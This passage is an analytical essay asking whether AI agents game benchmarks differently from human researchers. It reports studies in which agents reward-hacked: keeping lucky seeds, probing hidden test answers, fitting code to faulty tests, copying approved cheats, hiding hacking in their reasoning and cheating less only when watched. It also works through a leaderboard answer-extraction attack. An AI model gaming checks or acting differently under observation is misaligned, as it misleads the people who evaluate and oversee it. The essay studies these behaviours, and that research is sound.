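The case for a difference of degree starts from how agents game a score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* on nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 that had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, some of them wrong. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 meant that it did as well as if it had trained on the correct labels. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning four existing methods,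 and the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

The agents also gamed the task, in several ways:

- They trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the luckiest score and used it to train the next one.
- They worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.
- On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, which made the weak teacher unnecessary.
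- On programming problems, where the model was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, they ran the programs and read off the result.

The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found other ways to game it. But people had done most of these things before, so the results support Bowkis and colleagues less than they seem to. Researchers report their best seed, contest organisers limit submissions partly because entrants try to work out hidden answers, and Kaggle teams have read the right labels from timestamps. The least familiar trick was to group the programs by the language model that wrote them and learn which model's programs tended to be right. Wen and colleagues had mixed programs from many models to stop the agents from exploiting any one model's style.

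Some of the checks that work on people worked here too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries. They also took the agents' two best methods for judging chat answers and tested them on new kinds of problem. Much of the gain was real, since the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming worse. The method they tried on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, brought no significant improvement.

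Hidden test data did not always expose the shortcuts, which also worked on mathematics questions from a different source and on harder programming questions because those questions had the same patterns. Human research has the same weakness. For example, the recovered MNIST digits were off-centre in the same way as the original ones.

Submission limits worked less well. They suppressed the tricks only when agents were allowed about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions and kept using the tricks. But a limit can keep the damage small without stopping the attempts, and Wen and colleagues don't report how much the rationed tricks raised the score.

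Agents also resemble people in how they pick up bad habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) had agents solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. The agents were told not to write code just to pass that test. Of those working alone, 7 percent did it anyway. In teams whose shared record showed a colleague's cheat marked "accepted", 94 percent did, compared with 4 percent when the record held only honest work. Vaid likens this to research on descriptive norms, which finds that people do what they see others do and follow a rule less when they see someone break it with approval. Metric-learning researchers may have started tuning on test results in a similar way, since reviewers kept accepting papers that did.

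The label had a large effect. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent, but most agents still copied a cheat they knew the audit had rejected. When an AI reviewer read the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record. Part of the reason is probably that the record also showed them working code. Among lone agents, seeing a cheat without any author or label raised the number who cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

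The resemblance is limited because evaluators can clear an agent's memory between tasks, which nobody can do with a laboratory that has got used to a bad practice. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate fell to 39 percent.

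### Ordinary scientific checking

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that the usual ways of checking science should carry over to much of agents' work. He says some research can be evaluated just by whether it raises a number, while most experimental science also needs judgement about what a result means, which further experiments can test. He thinks experimental alignment research is about as hard to check as biology or physics, where people have a good record. He also expects companies to have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem, because reward hacking spoils their other research too.

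He is more doubtful about conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where people can only think and argue, and often never agree. Another of his reservations applies directly to norms. Researchers reading a colleague's work usually have some evidence that the colleague was trying to do good research, but they may not have such evidence about an AI system. A system that was deliberately deceiving its developers could also corrupt any evidence they gathered.

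Trust that colleagues report all their results has often been misplaced, though, since about half of the American psychologists surveyed admitted to publishing only the studies that "worked". With agents, evaluators can replace some of this trust with records. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers typically publish only their successes, while agents log every failed attempt by default. Readers of those logs can count how many seeds an agent tried, which readers of a human paper usually can't.

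Logs of an agent's reasoning are less reliable than logs of its actions. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models on programming tasks with scoring they could exploit. The models learned to reward hack even when the instructions prohibited it, and their written reasoning often hid or disguised the hacking.

### What more attempts can buy

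Agents can make far more attempts at a benchmark than people can, but in a simple example, a thousand times as many attempts less than doubles the amount by which the best score overstates accuracy. Suppose a test set has 10,000 examples and every model is truly 90 percent accurate. By chance, the models' scores vary with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. If their mistakes are independent, the best of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard deviations too high, or about 0.7 points. The best of 50,000 is about 4.2 standard deviations too high, or 1.3 points.

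The gain would be even smaller if the 50,000 models' mistakes were as correlated as those of the same-model forecasters (0.68). The inflation would then be multiplied by √(1 − 0.68), which reduces it to about 0.7 points. An agent with 50,000 such models would gain about as much from luck as a person with 50 independent ones.

Working out the answers from the score is different. Suppose every question has two possible answers and the score is precise enough to show when a single answer changes. The agent can change its uncertain answers one at a time, starting with the least certain, resubmit after each change, and keep whichever version scored higher. If half of its uncertain answers are wrong, every two submissions add one correct answer on average.

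| Submissions | Inflation from keeping the best of equally good, independent models | Inflation from testing uncertain answers one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.7 points | 0.25 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 points | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 10 points (a perfect score) |
| 50,000 | 1.3 points | 10 points (nothing left to gain) |

True accuracy stays at 90 percent throughout. More generally, the 2015 bounds show that once submissions outnumber examples, a score no longer guarantees anything about true accuracy if it was used to choose each next step.

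Making more attempts therefore has little effect by itself, whereas changing the method has a large one. But the number of attempts affects which method works better. With 50 submissions, keeping the luckiest model is more effective than testing answers, and the two methods break even at around 160. A researcher limited to a few dozen submissions gains little from testing answers, the more blatant trick, while an agent with thousands has much more to gain from it, even if the agent is no less scrupulous.

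The table also suggests why Wen and colleagues' submission limits may have been more useful than they sound. Their paper describes agents that picked out the five answers they were least sure of. On a test set of 10,000, correcting all five would add 0.05 percentage points, and even 100 submissions used this way could add no more than one point. The limits would protect a small test set much less.

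None of this is specific to AI. Blum and Hardt's leaderboard attack needs only a short program, which a person could run. The calculation supports the view that the difference is one of degree as long as agents stick to methods that people also use. That support quickly disappears when anyone, human or AI, starts extracting answers instead of selecting models.

### Five points of comparison

People and agents can be compared on five factors that affect how much they game a score. "Measured" means somebody counted or tested the factor, though not always on the same tasks. "Inferred" means the evidence is indirect or comes from a few exposed cases.

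| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Measured: 17 analyses per team on the immigration data | Measured: 18 to 53 analyses per run on the same data |
| Range of exploits considered | Inferred from cases that came to light | Measured in part, from logs |
| Knowledge that the act is illegitimate | Measured by survey: most defended what they had done | Measured from written reasoning: most saw the conflict, and a third called their own approach a hack |
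| Response to being told not to | Unknown | Measured: from almost no effect to complete compliance |
| Cost of being caught | Inferred from cases: lost jobs, bans, retractions | Unknown |

Nobody records the tricks that researchers think of and reject, so the range of human exploits is known only from people who went ahead and got caught. Agents' logs show more of the tricks they consider, but evaluators usually study tasks where they expect gaming. Given these limits, it seems fair to conclude that a single group of agents may try, within days, tricks that turned up in human research in separate cases over many years.

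Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models 20 small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. The instructions told agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts. The other five, from different companies, cheated in 65 to 100 percent of their attempts, mostly by fitting their code to the faulty test. In 97 percent of the 467 cheating attempts, the agent acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning, and in 34 percent it called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating.

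An agent can recognise a conflict without knowing that an act is wrong, particularly when its instructions favour different actions. The lower figure is better evidence of that knowledge, though an agent may know without writing it down. Psychologists who admitted questionable practices mostly rated their own conduct as defensible, which suggests that people believe their excuses more often than agents do. However, the survey asked about milder acts, and the psychologists had had years to find a justification.

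Neither AI models' nor human researchers' stated principles are a good guide to their conduct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, and when Ozer and Nti asked it to imagine human impulses, it gave moral reasons for 88 of 100 refusals. It then cheated in 86 percent of the programming tasks. The Dutch researchers surveyed by Gopalakrishna and colleagues strongly endorsed scientific norms, yet half of them frequently engaged in at least one questionable practice. Stronger endorsement was associated with about 21 percent lower odds of fabrication or falsification, but the estimate is so uncertain that there may be no link.

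How much an instruction reduces gaming by agents depends heavily on its content. The general warning that Prasad and colleagues gave agents in BAITBENCH had little effect. But when Ozer and Nti added a sentence telling agents that the specification took priority and that they should leave the faulty test failing and report it, all seven models stopped cheating, in all 280 attempts. That sentence gave the agents exact directions and made an honest failure acceptable, so part of the earlier cheating probably came from unclear instructions.

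A warning from another agent also reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 when one honest agent sent a message naming the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 with two such messages. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated even after a warning.

Nobody has run a comparable experiment on people, so we don't know whether they obey benchmark rules more reliably than agents do. Baidu's team exceeded a limit printed on the upload page while other teams apparently kept to it, but that is a single case involving a disputed rule.

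The case for a difference of kind is strongest in the consequences of being caught. A researcher can lose a job, a reputation and years of work, and has to live with the result. The Dutch researchers rated the likelihood that reviewers would detect questionable practices at 4.3 out of 7, so the threat seems real to them but not overwhelming. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model, but it is unclear whether this prospect deters a model as dismissal deters a person. Ozer and Nti found that threatening three models with shutdown if they failed left their cheating rate unchanged, at about two thirds. The threat was tied to failure, not cheating, but the result suggests that the models' behaviour did not depend much on their own survival.

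Some models nonetheless cheated less when told they would be watched. Ozer and Nti gave half of the agents a note saying that a human auditor would review every change to their files. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate fell from 97 to 75 percent, and that of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fell from 95 to 43 percent. Three other models changed little or not at all. In the planned analysis of the original five models, which did not include Kimi, the overall effect was not statistically significant. The note mentioned no penalty, so calculating what they stood to lose does not explain why the two models cheated less.

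The variation among models weakens the idea that agents differ from people in kind. On identical tasks, gaming rates ranged from zero to 100 percent. Vaid also found that Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had an accepted cheat to copy, although older Claude models had the highest gaming rates in BAITBENCH. A claim about how "agents" behave may not hold for every model, or for the same company's models a few months later.

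Sanctions can also fall on whoever deploys the agent, as they do under Terminal-Bench's rules. A laboratory that lost its leaderboard place whenever its agents cheated would have a reason to choose models that cheat less and to read their logs. Fear of exposure would then still deter people, even if it never deterred the model.
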